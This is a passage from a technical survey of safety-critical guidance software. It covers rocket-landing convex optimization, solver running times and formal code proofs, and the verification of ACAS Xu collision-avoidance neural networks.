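NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Masten Space Systems, a small rocket company, tested lossless convexification on Masten's Xombie, a rocket that takes off and lands vertically. They used an algorithm called G-FOLD (Guidance for Fuel Optimal Large Diverts), which included the glide-slope constraint. A divert is a sideways move to a new landing point, and one of Xombie's covered 750 metres. Malyuta and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on flying trajectories that G-FOLD had computed, and a 2014 paper on guidance that computed large diverts on board. Related work in the same programme explored ways to reduce onboard computing, including a complete lookup table of solutions calculated before the flight.

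The Falcon 9 is the best-known rocket that lands using onboard convex optimization. SpaceX needs 99% of landings to fall within about 10 metres of the target on a drone ship and within about 30 metres at Cape Canaveral. Blackmore writes that the rocket must compute its final divert autonomously in a fraction of a second, and that failing to find a feasible solution in time "will crash the spacecraft into the ground". A feasible but wasteful solution may also cause a crash by using up the propellant. To compute the divert in time, SpaceX uses CVXGEN, a program by Mattingley and Boyd that generates a fast solver for one specified family of convex problems.

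Blackmore does not give the equations that the Falcon 9 solves. The guarantees he cites concern Mars, and Earth's atmosphere is about 100 times as dense, so aerodynamic forces become the main concern instead of a small disturbance. Malyuta and colleagues only "hypothesize" that the Falcon 9's algorithm is closely related to lossless convexification. The public record therefore supports the claim that onboard convex optimization lands rockets, but it does not establish that the lossless theorem covers those landings. It also cannot replace a formal proof of the flight code or civil qualification.

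Less detail is available about later users. In 2021 NASA was testing successive convexification as an experimental payload on Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket, as part of a project to develop a new landing computer. New Shepard has landed within metres of its target, but Blackmore does not say what method it used. By 2024, lossless convexification was a baseline for work on Moon landings, according to Luo and colleagues.

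### A submillisecond solver and what it gives up

Spacecraft computers are slow because their electronics must withstand radiation. NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a RAD750 processor, a design about 20 years old. One successive-convexification method for landing through an atmosphere took about 0.6 seconds to run on a radiation-hardened processor. A rocket falling at 210 metres per second covers 126 metres in that time.

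Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Submillisecond Sequential Convex Optimization for Powered Landing via Dynamics Condensation and xPIPG*, cut the time to well under a millisecond on a desktop-class processor, an Intel Core i7-10875H. Their simulated rocket weighs 32 tonnes and starts 2.5 km up at 210 metres per second. The model includes drag, changing mass and a free flight time, but no rotation and no glide slope. They compared their program with ECOS, an established convex solver, working through a fuller version of the same landing on the same machine:

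| | Li and colleagues' solver | ECOS |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a complete plan | 0.374 ms | 24.96 ms |
| 99th percentile | 0.512 ms | 32.55 ms |
| Slowest of 100 perturbed starts | 0.81 ms | 59.19 ms |
| Perturbed starts with a valid plan | 100 | 100 |
| Propellant used | 3,464.57 kg | 3,463.61 kg |

The two programs minimize slightly different objectives and differ in many other details, so the ratio of 67 between their medians does not measure how much any single idea helps.

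Part of the gain comes from an exact algebraic simplification. Once the equations are linear, the thrusts determine every intermediate position and velocity, so the program eliminates those unknowns. This removes 217 variables and 210 equations, leaving 100 variables linked by six equations.

The rest of the gain involves approximations. At every inner step, the solver has to bring each thrust back within three limits: the maximum, the minimum and the pointing cone. An exact method repeats the corrections until all the limits hold at once. This program applies each correction only once, so the last correction can undo an earlier one. Li and colleagues give an example in which restoring the minimum pushes the thrust about 8% above the maximum. In an offline test on 50,000 random inputs, 9.5% of the results broke a limit. The step size is based on an estimate, but a proof would need a guaranteed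 bound. The outer loop also accepts every new trajectory in full, without the test that standard successive convexification uses to reject bad ones.

Because of these choices, the paper does not claim that the program converges exactly to the optimum, even for its own approximate problems. Instead, the program checks the finished plan's thrust, pointing, mass and final state at each of 31 time points, and if a check fails, it keeps the last valid command. In a separate, more accurate simulation of the main case, the rocket ended 0.18 metres from the target, and its thrust dipped 1.7 newtons below the minimum of 338,000 newtons between time points. The dip is harmless, but it shows that checking 31 points does not prove the whole flight stays within the limits.

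This is a substantial loss of verifiability. When the problem is convex, a solver can be guaranteed before launch to find a plan whenever one exists. Standard successive convexification is guaranteed only to converge, possibly to a trajectory that no engine can fly, and this program lacks even that guarantee. The evidence that it will find a plan is that it succeeded in all 100 trials, with starting positions and velocities varied by up to 10%. By the same statistics as for the braking network, this supports a failure rate below about 3% for starts like those tested. The check on each plan can reject an invalid trajectory but not replace it, and a falling rocket can follow its old command only for a limited time. The check also does not bound the wasted fuel, because the program supplies no duality gap.

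The program has also not been proven to always meet its deadline. The reported figure is the 99th percentile of execution times on a Windows machine, which the authors acknowledge is not a worst-case time. The main case needed four outer rounds and 336 inner updates in total, but the program allows up to 25 rounds with up to 6,000 updates in each, more than 400 times as many updates.

Without guaranteed convergence, the safety argument for this solver is much like one for a neural network whose output goes through the same check. The solver still has an advantage because it works from the equations of motion for whatever state the rocket is in and does not depend on having seen similar states in training. But its speed may not justify its weaker guarantees when a slower method with stronger ones also meets the deadline.

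### Guidance networks

The argument for using neural networks is based on the limits of the solvers. Wang (2026), in *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization*, acknowledges that lossless convexification guarantees the optimum in a bounded number of iterations, but only for problems with a favourable structure. For other problems, iteration counts vary and convergence becomes sensitive again. A trained network has a short, predictable running time, and it can learn from optimal trajectories even if they took a long time to compute offline.

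Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo introduced the approach for spacecraft with low-thrust engines. They computed many optimal trajectories in advance and trained networks to reproduce the control at each state. Engineers call these networks guidance and control networks, or G&CNETs. *Tiny Recursive Control* (2025) applies the approach to rocket landing, with a network trained on 4,812 optimal descents. The plotted trajectories start 1,500 to 2,500 metres up and within 500 metres of the pad horizontally. They all converge on the pad, stay inside the glide-slope cone and closely follow the optimal trajectories.

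Wang objects that networks of this kind learn the physics only from their training examples. In states that the training data cover poorly, their output is not guaranteed to obey the equations of motion, respect the constraints or come close to the optimum. Networks trained by reinforcement learning have the same weakness.

Wang's alternative uses no precomputed trajectories. It builds on the optimality conditions that also underlie lossless convexification, under which the multiplier on velocity changes at a constant rate and the thrust points opposite to it. One small network takes the starting state and outputs the flight time and the two vectors that determine this multiplier. A second network outputs the position, velocity and mass over time. A formula computes the thrust, so no network has to learn it. Training reduces the residuals, the amounts by which the outputs fail to satisfy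 the equations of motion and the remaining optimality conditions. Wang compared the trained network with an independent numerical solution at six starting states, ran 80 further random simulations, and reports close agreement and consistently small residuals.

The formula for the network's output forces the trajectory to end exactly on the pad at zero speed, even if the network is untrained and its parameters are random. Training has to make the commanded thrust produce that trajectory. Wang derives a bound that converts the residual into limits on the error in touchdown position, touchdown speed and flight time, which is more than most guidance networks provide. However, training minimizes an average over randomly drawn starts, so the residual can be large at one of them even when the average is low. The accompanying convergence result shows that training approaches a point where small changes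 to the parameters stop helping, not that the resulting network is good.

The landing problem is also easier than the one G-FOLD solves. Wang's engine can throttle down to zero, which removes the lower thrust limit that makes powered descent nonconvex, and the problem has no glide slope or pointing limit. The objective penalizes squared thrust plus flight time instead of fuel burned. The results therefore do not yet show that such a network can replace a convex solver on the problem G-FOLD solves.

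Other researchers have sought stability guarantees. A guidance law is stable if a vehicle that starts slightly off its intended path stays near it and, in the stronger versions, returns to it. *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (2026) cites work that establishes such guarantees for G&CNETs. It also cites work based on Lyapunov functions, some of which covers constraints as well. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that provably shrinks as the vehicle moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Stability alone does not ensure a successful landing, because a stable law can reduce the error too slowly for a rocket that has 20 seconds left, or require more propellant than the rocket has.

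A network can also assist a solver without replacing it. In *Improving Computational Efficiency for Powered Descent Guidance via Transformer-based Tight Constraint Prediction* (2023), a transformer predicts which constraints will be tight, meaning that the optimal trajectory reaches their limits. The solver can then ignore the other constraints and solve a smaller problem. If the prediction is wrong, checking the trajectory against the full list of constraints can reveal any violations, and the computer can then solve the complete problem if there is enough time.

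## Proving a solver's code correct and its deadline met

A theorem about an algorithm does not show that the program on board implements it correctly or finishes in time. Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020) pointed out in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* that solvers were already landing rockets such as the Falcon 9 but were not yet qualified to the level that civil aircraft and crewed rockets require. The newer solver papers discussed below report proofs and running times but no qualified solver. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company that qualified one would have little reason to publish the fact.

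Safety-critical software is slow and expensive to develop. In *Semantics of Optimization for Real Time Intelligent Embedded Systems (SORTIES)*, Açikmese, Feron and colleagues estimate that its developers write 0.6 to 1 line of code per hour and that half of the engineering budget goes to verification and validation. At that rate, one developer would need 25 to 42 working weeks to write a 1,000-line solver. Their project aimed to have a program write the code and the evidence for it together, an approach known as credible autocoding.

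### Contracts and proof obligations

In Cohen and colleagues' version, an engineer writes a short text file that describes the control problem, including the model, the constraints, the objective and how far ahead to plan. A program called an autocoder turns this file into C code and adds annotations, which are comments in a formal language. Many of the annotations are contracts, which state what must hold before and after a function runs.

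Suppose one line of the braking car's C code computes the braking rate a = v²/(2d) from the speed v and the remaining distance d, and the contract requires a result of at most 8. To check this contract, Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, works backwards from the requirement. It replaces a with v²/(2d) and finds that v² ≤ 16d must hold before the line runs. If the contract restricts the function to speeds from 0 to 20 and distances of at least 25, the remaining proof obligation is to show that these limits imply v² ≤ 16d.

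Frama-C passes the obligation to Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold). Alt-Ergo checks whether any speed v and distance d within the limits make v² larger than 16d. None do, because v² is at most 400 and 16d is at least 400. This proves, without running the line, that it meets its contract for every permitted input.

Most contracts in the generated solver are similarly simple. For example, the contract for a function that computes a vector's length requires the result to equal that length and to be positive unless the vector is zero. The second condition matters because the program later divides by the result. Cohen and colleagues kept the functions small and put most of the mathematics into separate lemmas about matrices and ellipsoids, so that Alt-Ergo could prove each obligation. Together, the contracts and lemmas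 support the requirement that, after a fixed number of iterations, the whole program returns a point that satisfies every constraint and whose objective value exceeds the optimum by at most a set amount.

### The ellipsoid method

The chosen algorithm, the ellipsoid method, is old and slow. It encloses the optimum in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with as many dimensions as the problem has unknowns, and repeatedly cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the program uses that constraint's gradient to find a half in which every point also violates it. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the program uses the objective's gradient to find a half in which no point has a lower objective value than the centre. It then discards that half and computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other.

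In two dimensions, if a step discards the right half of a disc of radius 1, the new ellipse is the smallest one containing the left half. Its centre is a third of a unit to the left of the disc's, and its half-width of 2/3 and half-height of 1.155 give it 77% of the disc's area. With n unknowns, each step multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(n+1))), whatever the direction of the cut. For 16 unknowns, each step reduces the volume by at least 2.9%.

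To infer accuracy from volume, engineers must know in advance the radius R of a ball that contains every permitted choice, the radius r of a ball that fits inside the permitted set, and an upper bound V on the difference in cost between any two permitted choices. For a desired accuracy ε, they can shrink a copy of the permitted set towards the optimum by multiplying all distances from the optimum by ε/V. Because the problem is convex, every point in this copy costs at most ε more than the optimum, and the copy still contains a ball of radius rε/V.

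Once the ellipsoid has less volume than that small ball, the cuts must have removed some point of the copy. That point satisfies the constraints, so only a cut based on the objective can have removed it, and the centre at that moment was permitted and cost no more. The best permitted centre so far is therefore within ε of the optimum. Getting there means reducing the volume by a factor of (RV/(rε))ⁿ, which takes

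N = 2n(n+1) ln(RV/(rε)) steps.

Interior-point methods, which most modern solvers use, need far fewer steps than the ellipsoid method. Cohen and colleagues preferred the ellipsoid method because its convergence proof is simple enough to carry over to the code, and because earlier work had shown how hard it is to guarantee the numerical accuracy of interior-point methods. They consider the ellipsoid method viable where safety matters more than performance.

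If successive cuts in the ellipsoid method keep the same direction, the ellipsoid becomes extremely long and thin, and the numbers that describe it grow exponentially. The program was therefore modified to trim any ellipsoid that becomes too long, which puts a fixed limit on those numbers. Without this limit, no one could bound the rounding errors in advance.

### The helicopter example

Cohen and colleagues tried the autocoder on a simulated two-motor laboratory helicopter that can rise, pitch and travel. The controller had to land it from 25 degrees of elevation and 15 degrees of travel without hitting the ground on the way. It replanned every half second over a horizon of six points. Eliminating the equations of motion leaves 16 unknowns, which matches five pairs of motor voltages plus six auxiliary variables for the objective.

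For this problem, R = 322, r = 8.0612, V = 162 and ε = 0.25. The logarithm is 10.16 and its multiplier is 2 × 16 × 17 = 544, so the bound is 5,528 steps.

That count assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds results to about 16 digits, so a rounded ellipsoid can miss a sliver of the true one, and that sliver may contain the optimum. The program therefore widens every ellipsoid by a factor λ = 1.000695, which should cover the worst rounding error. Widening undoes part of each step's progress, so Cohen and colleagues raise the count to 6,817. One solve took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop processor, within the half-second interval.

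The figure of 6,817 steps appears to be too low. The factor λ stretches the ellipsoid along all 16 axes, so by the paper's definition of volume it multiplies the volume by λ¹⁶, but the derivation uses λ⁸. Correcting the exponent while keeping the same λ raises the count to about 8,890. Stopping at 6,817 guarantees an accuracy of only about 2.7 instead of 0.25. The additional steps would bring the solve time to roughly 0.26 seconds, so the controller would still meet its deadline.

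The slip is in a part of the argument that no tool checked. Frama-C and Alt-Ergo verified the generated functions against their contracts and proved the lemmas behind the convergence theorem. Those contracts contain exact equalities, which hold for real numbers but generally not for rounded ones. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their rounding analysis was "purely manual" and leave its formal validation to future work. The proofs also assume the basic axioms about matrices and optimization problems. Nobody verified control requirements, such as the helicopter's stability.

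A smaller gap in the example is that the values of R, r and V hold only for starting states whose norm is at most 27. The limits in the input file make sense only if the angles are in degrees, and in degrees the simulated landing starts from a state with norm √(25² + 15²), or about 29.2. Strictly, then, the theorem does not cover the first solve of the demonstration. A flight program would need to check that the measured state is within the proven range, which would take one line of code.

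### A code-level proof of an interior-point method

*Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Davy, Feron and colleagues, 2018) presented the first code-level proof of an interior-point method, using the same tools.

An interior-point method keeps away from the edges of the permitted set by adding a penalty that grows without limit near them. In the braking problem, minimizing a gives the same answer as minimizing a², and it makes the problem linear. The method then minimizes

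t·a − ln(a − 5) − ln(8 − a)

for increasing values of t. At t = 0 only the penalty counts, and the minimum is halfway between the limits, at 6.5. Raising t to 1, 10 and 100 moves the minimum to 5.70, 5.10 and 5.01. The program follows this path with Newton steps, each of which approximates the function by a quadratic and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. If t rises too quickly, the next jump may start outside the region in which Newton's method reliably converges.

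The proof rests on three facts that every pass through the loop preserves: the current point satisfies the constraints, it stays close enough to the path, and t has grown at least at a fixed rate. Because the growth rate determines how many passes the program needs, the generated code runs a fixed number of them instead of looping until a test succeeds. Alt-Ergo could not find such a proof on its own, so Davy and colleagues broke it into many small lemmas, which their generator writes anew for each problem.

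For a problem with three unknowns and nine constraints, the whole proof took just over two minutes. The number of proof obligations grows with the square of the number of unknowns, and the main experiments had only two to four unknowns.

The work makes substantial simplifications. The method handles only linear objectives and constraints, and it must be given a starting point near the centre of the permitted set. The proof treats the computer's numbers as real numbers, with no rounding. Davy and colleagues also assumed several results as axioms, including the correctness of the routine that solves linear equations and of the formulas for the derivatives. They describe the work as a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that SMT solvers can handle the logic of such a loop, but a flight program would be likely to go wrong in the numerical routines inside the loop.

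### Why an iteration cap is no guarantee

Nearly every solver has a setting for the maximum number of iterations, which limits the running time but not the error. For this reason, *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) calls relying on this setting to meet a deadline "cheating".

A solver that meets its deadline by capping its iterations can return an unsafe answer. In the braking problem, the simple multiplier method halves its error at every step. With a cap of three iterations, it stops at λ = 8.75 instead of 10 and returns a braking rate of 4.375, which violates the constraint a ≥ 5. The car then stops 4.3 metres from the wall instead of 10.

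Wu and colleagues also require that, by the deadline, the solver either return an answer of a stated accuracy or report that the problem is infeasible. Most earlier bounds on the number of iterations depend on the numbers in the problem as well as its size. Such bounds are acceptable when those numbers are fixed and only the starting state changes, because engineers can do a computationally demanding analysis once. Such bounds do not work when the controller updates its model at every step, as many controllers for nonlinear systems do. Active-set methods, which guess which constraints are tight and correct the guess, can need exponentially many iterations. Most interior-point software uses Mehrotra's method, which typically finishes in fewer than 50 iterations but has no general convergence proof and diverges on some examples.

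### An iteration count that depends only on size and accuracy

EIQP solves convex quadratic programs, which have a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints. It embeds the original problem in a larger one with two additional variables, τ and κ. If τ is positive at the larger problem's solution, the original problem has a solution, which EIQP recovers by dividing by τ. If κ is positive, the original problem has no solution, and dividing by κ gives a certificate that none exists.

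Every run starts with all variables equal to 1, after a rescaling that limits the initial error to n + 1. Here n is the number of variables plus the number of constraint rows. Each iteration then multiplies the error by exactly 1 − 0.414213/√(n+1). The constant is just under √2 − 1, the limit up to which the proof can ensure that a full Newton step keeps all the variables positive. To bring the error down to ε, the program needs

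ln((n+1)/ε) / −ln(1 − 0.414213/√(n+1)) iterations, rounded up.

For n = 100 and ε = 0.000001, the error has to fall by a factor of 101 million, so its natural logarithm has to fall by 18.43. Each iteration removes 4.12% of the error, which lowers the logarithm by 0.0421. The ratio of the two is 437.9, so the program runs 438 iterations.

The solver runs 438 iterations on every problem of this size, easy or hard, and each iteration solves one system of linear equations by a direct method with a fixed number of operations. At n = 400 it needs only 948 iterations, although each takes about 64 times as much work. An ellipsoid method with 100 unknowns and the helicopter's values of R, r, V and ε would need about 205,000 steps, though each step would take less computation.

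The guaranteed accuracy ε applies to the larger, rescaled problem. To recover a solution to the original problem, the program divides by τ and undoes the rescaling. Both operations can magnify the error by an amount that depends on the data, so the accuracy in the engineer's own units also depends on the data, even though the iteration count does not.

This may be what appears in one of the paper's tests, in which the controller steers a standard aircraft model, AFTI-16, with a deadline of 50 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸ and varied the planning horizon:

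| Steps planned ahead | Time per solve | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

They attribute the violations to poor conditioning at longer horizons, meaning that small errors there have large effects. A smaller ε removes the violations but takes more time. They recommend a horizon of 10 for their processor.

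The times are measurements on a desktop Mac. In a second test, on adaptive cruise control, the program took an average of 0.065 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.008, to solve small problems of the kind that safety filters also use. Wu and colleagues describe a time below 0.075 milliseconds as certified, but that limit is only slightly more than one standard deviation above the average. A worst-case execution time would need an analysis of the processor, including its memory delays and interruptions by other programs. Fixing the number of iterations makes that analysis much easier but doesn't replace it. The convergence proof was also done on paper and assumes exact arithmetic, and the C code has no machine-checked proof like the ones for the ellipsoid and interior-point programs.

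### Detecting infeasibility

A controller that detects in time that its problem is infeasible can switch to a backup, as the car did when it applied full braking. The ellipsoid program cannot detect this, because its proof assumes that the permitted set contains a ball of radius r.

Wu and colleagues generated 100 random problems at each of several levels of conditioning and made them infeasible by adding contradictory constraints. EIQP identified every one as infeasible. MATLAB's standard solver, quadprog, missed more of them as the conditioning worsened, and the popular solver OSQP missed some even with up to 500,000 iterations. In the cruise-control test, EIQP also detected that the problem became infeasible when the car's maximum deceleration fell from 0.4 to 0.375 times gravity.

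The random test contained no feasible problems, so it could not show whether EIQP raises false alarms by reporting feasible problems as infeasible. EIQP reports infeasibility if τ is smaller than κ after the last iteration, but the theorem applies to the exact solution, which the program only approximates. If a problem is barely feasible, both numbers could still be small at that point, and the comparison could give the wrong answer. A controller that brakes hard after a false alarm is safe on most roads, but a landing rocket may have no equally safe backup.

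### A faster solver for box constraints

EIQP always runs its full number of iterations, which wastes time on easy problems. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method that stops as soon as it reaches the required accuracy and still has a proven maximum number of iterations. It works only with box constraints, meaning that the only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each variable. The middle of the box always satisfies these limits, so the problem is always feasible and the method doesn't have to search for a starting point.

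Limits on motors and brakes fit this form. A limit on the vehicle's position usually does not, because position depends on all the earlier commands together. Engineers can turn such a limit into a penalty in the objective, but the solver may then violate the limit when doing so improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty.

In a simulated wave-control problem with 40 variables, the new method took 29 iterations on average and ran five times faster than the group's earlier box-only solver, which always needs 202. The paper's comparison here does not include EIQP. The speedup is an average, but a hard deadline depends on the maximum time. The paper lists a worst case of 271 iterations for this problem, but its formula gives 343. Each iteration solves two systems of linear equations instead of one, so the guaranteed maximum is 686 solves, more than three times the older method's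 202. The new method frees processor time for other tasks, but an engineer who has to reserve time for the worst case is better off with the older one.

### Convergence bounds checked by a proof assistant

Convergence proofs like these take pages of algebra, and the λ⁸ in the helicopter example shows how easily an error can go unnoticed. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof with a small trusted core. *Lean-PEP* (Guo and Ang, 2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check worst-case bounds for two simple optimization algorithms.

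The bounds come from performance estimation, which treats finding the worst case as an optimization problem. For gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, the problem is to find the convex function and starting point for which the algorithm ends furthest above the minimum value. The function's slope can change at a rate of at most L, and the starting point must be within a distance R of a minimum. The problem is finite because only the function's values and slopes at a few points matter. A numerical solver returns a certificate, a set of nonnegative weights on the constraints that prove a bound, much as λ did in the braking problem. The tool reconstructs the weights as exact fractions, and Lean checks the resulting identity. A general theorem, proved once, extends the bound to every function and starting point the problem allows.

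For one step of gradient descent with step length 1/L, the bound is LR²/6, which is 1.5 when L = 1 and R = 3. No smaller bound can hold, because the function that equals z²/2 up to z = 1 and continues as the straight line z − 1/2 reaches it exactly. At the starting point z = 3 the slope is 1, so the step leads to z = 2, where the function is 1.5 above its minimum.

The main example is two steps of proximal gradient descent, a variant of gradient descent that allows a second, non-smooth term in the objective. The checked bound is 62,500/499,999 times LR², where the coefficient exceeds the known best value of 1/8 by about 0.00000025 because of the conversion to fractions. Guo and Ang ran the solver with eight settings and obtained seven distinct certificates, each of which Lean verified in 46 to 68 seconds.

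A test of Lean-PEP shows why checking a certificate's algebra is not enough. The test replaced an assumption of the problem with the false claim that the objective is at most zero. A certificate for the bound zero then passed the algebraic check, because the bound followed from that claim. Lean-PEP rejected the certificate because the submitted problem no longer matched the algorithm.

These results are not yet enough to verify a controller. They cover one to three steps, whereas EIQP takes hundreds. They also require the second term to be finite everywhere, which rules out hard constraints such as a brake limit. The theorems assume exact arithmetic and do not cover running time or any particular program. For now, they are useful for removing algebra done by hand from the evidence.

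### Yes-or-no decisions

All these deadlines depend on convexity. Many control problems involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. This makes them mixed-integer problems, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These problems are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

The usual method for problems with yes-or-no decisions is branch and bound. It fixes one decision at a time, computes a lower bound on the cost of every plan that could follow, and drops the branch if that bound is higher than the cost of the best plan found so far. The number of branches it can drop depends on the problem's data, so solution times can vary widely between problems of the same size. A guarantee has to cover the case in which it can drop almost none. With ten decisions, that may mean solving 1,024 convex problems. At 438 iterations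 each, the total is 448,512 iterations, and every further decision doubles it. In the standard formulation, avoiding a four-sided obstacle over a ten-step plan requires 40 decisions, one for each side at each step, which gives about a trillion combinations.

*Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose yes-or-no values before the system runs, so the controller doesn't have to choose them within the deadline. A program divides the possible starting states into regions and assigns a set of values to each. A verifier then searches for a starting state in which the assigned values leave no permitted plan. If it finds one, the program splits that region and tries again, until the verifier proves that no such state remains. During operation, the controller looks up the values and solves only for the continuous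 variables.

The certificate covers a plan's feasibility but not its objective value, so the vehicle may take the longer way round an obstacle. It also applies only to the range of states the engineers chose, and they assume that a feasible plan exists for every state in that range. If fixing the yes-or-no values leaves a convex quadratic program, a solver such as EIQP can handle it in a known number of iterations. In Zamponi and colleagues' example, the vehicle must either stay still or move at or above a minimum speed. That minimum makes the problem nonconvex even after the yes-or-no values are fixed, as a rocket engine's minimum thrust does.

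## Aircraft collision avoidance: an exact table or a neural network

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers solve every case in advance and store the answers, so the controller does not have to solve anything in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) to succeed TCAS, the last-resort warning system that large airliners have to carry. ACAS Xa, the version for crewed airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it was approved for European airspace in March 2025 and is now replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also command turns, and most of the neural network research concerns this horizontal part. Both versions try to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres)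 horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Here the exact method came first, and researchers proposed neural networks to replace it because the tables took up too much memory.

### Dynamic programming by hand

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

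The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which lists situations, called states, the probability of moving from each state to the next under each action, and a penalty for each undesirable event. The penalty is large for a collision and small for an alert. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state.

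A toy version has only four states, bands 0 to 3, which measure how far apart the aircraft will pass. Band 0 at the moment of passing is a collision and costs 100. If the aircraft flies straight for a second, it moves down a band with probability 0.1, moves up a band with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. (From band 0 it can only stay or move up.) Ordering a turn costs 1 and moves the aircraft up a band with probability 0.8. One second before the aircraft pass, the expected costs are:

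| Band | Fly straight | Turn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 | Turn |
| 1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 1 | Turn |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Fly straight |

The lower cost in each row becomes that band's value, and these values replace the collision cost in the calculation for two seconds before passing. In band 1, flying straight now costs 0.1 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.9, and turning costs 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, so the aircraft should turn. In band 2, flying straight costs only 0.1, because the aircraft can still turn a second later if it drifts closer.

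The costs reflect a judgment about how many alerts are worth issuing to prevent one collision. If an alert cost 12 instead of 1, the best choice in band 1 at the last second would be to fly straight and accept a 10% chance of collision. Dynamic programming would solve the problem exactly with either cost.

The real calculation has far more states. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) covers five lookup tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 10 values for the time until loss of vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each speed, for a total of 89,799,840 states. For every state, the table lists each advisory's expected cost, called its score. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest state and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

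### Forty-five small networks

For an earlier prototype, dynamic programming produced a table with hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers made the table 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores changed smoothly, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimates that older avionics computers could hold about 120 megabytes. Newer hardware has room for the table, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive.

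A neural network was trained to reproduce the table's scores. An ordinary error measure was poorly suited to this training because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order. The training therefore penalized errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. With this change, the network matched the table on 90 to 94% of the states where the table's best advisory was a turn, compared with 72 to 74% without it.

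The network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. An unmanned aircraft may have to handle up to 30 intruders, which requires hundreds of network evaluations within a second. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each was about a fiftieth the size of the original network, and only one ran at a time, so the system was slightly faster than the table.

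In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, compressing the table into networks caused almost no loss of performance on three measures. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0001451 with the networks and 0.0001472 with the table, a difference of about 21 near collisions that could easily be chance. The networks reversed the direction of an advisory more often (in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%) but issued slightly fewer alerts.

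### Proofs about single outputs

Simulations test a network only on sampled inputs, and it can behave badly between the samples. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that can search a whole range of inputs. Each hidden unit in these networks passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we know which units are passing their input on, the network reduces to a set of linear equations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. Reluplex first tries to satisfy all the equations without deciding which case applies, and splits the problem in two only when it repeatedly fails to repair the same unit. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, so some problems may still take exponential time.

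For each of ten desired properties, Reluplex searched for an input that would violate it. It proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, and that one network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. It proved a property about the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, much slower intruder on 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after a total of about 110 hours. For a different property, it found an input where the network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network.

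Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, and its developers do not guarantee that its proofs are correct despite rounding errors. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) avoid this problem by rounding the inputs to a fixed grid before they reach the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a program can try them all. For networks trained on a simplified open-source version of the tables, there were 860,672 inputs. Running the larger of two test networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds, while a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check one property. Running this check on the flight hardware also covers that hardware's rounding.

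Each of these results concerns a single input and its output, so a network can satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of turns that each look reasonable.

### Searching backward from collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whole encounters by starting from the collisions. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 cells by position, heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout.

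Suppose the last advisory in one cell was a strong left turn. The program undoes one second of that turn to find the situations the aircraft could have been in a second earlier. It rounds those situations to a grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps only those where a network would have ordered a strong left turn. Then it repeats the process for the second before that. If no situations are left, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the system's maximum range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters without rounding to see whether the original networks failed too.

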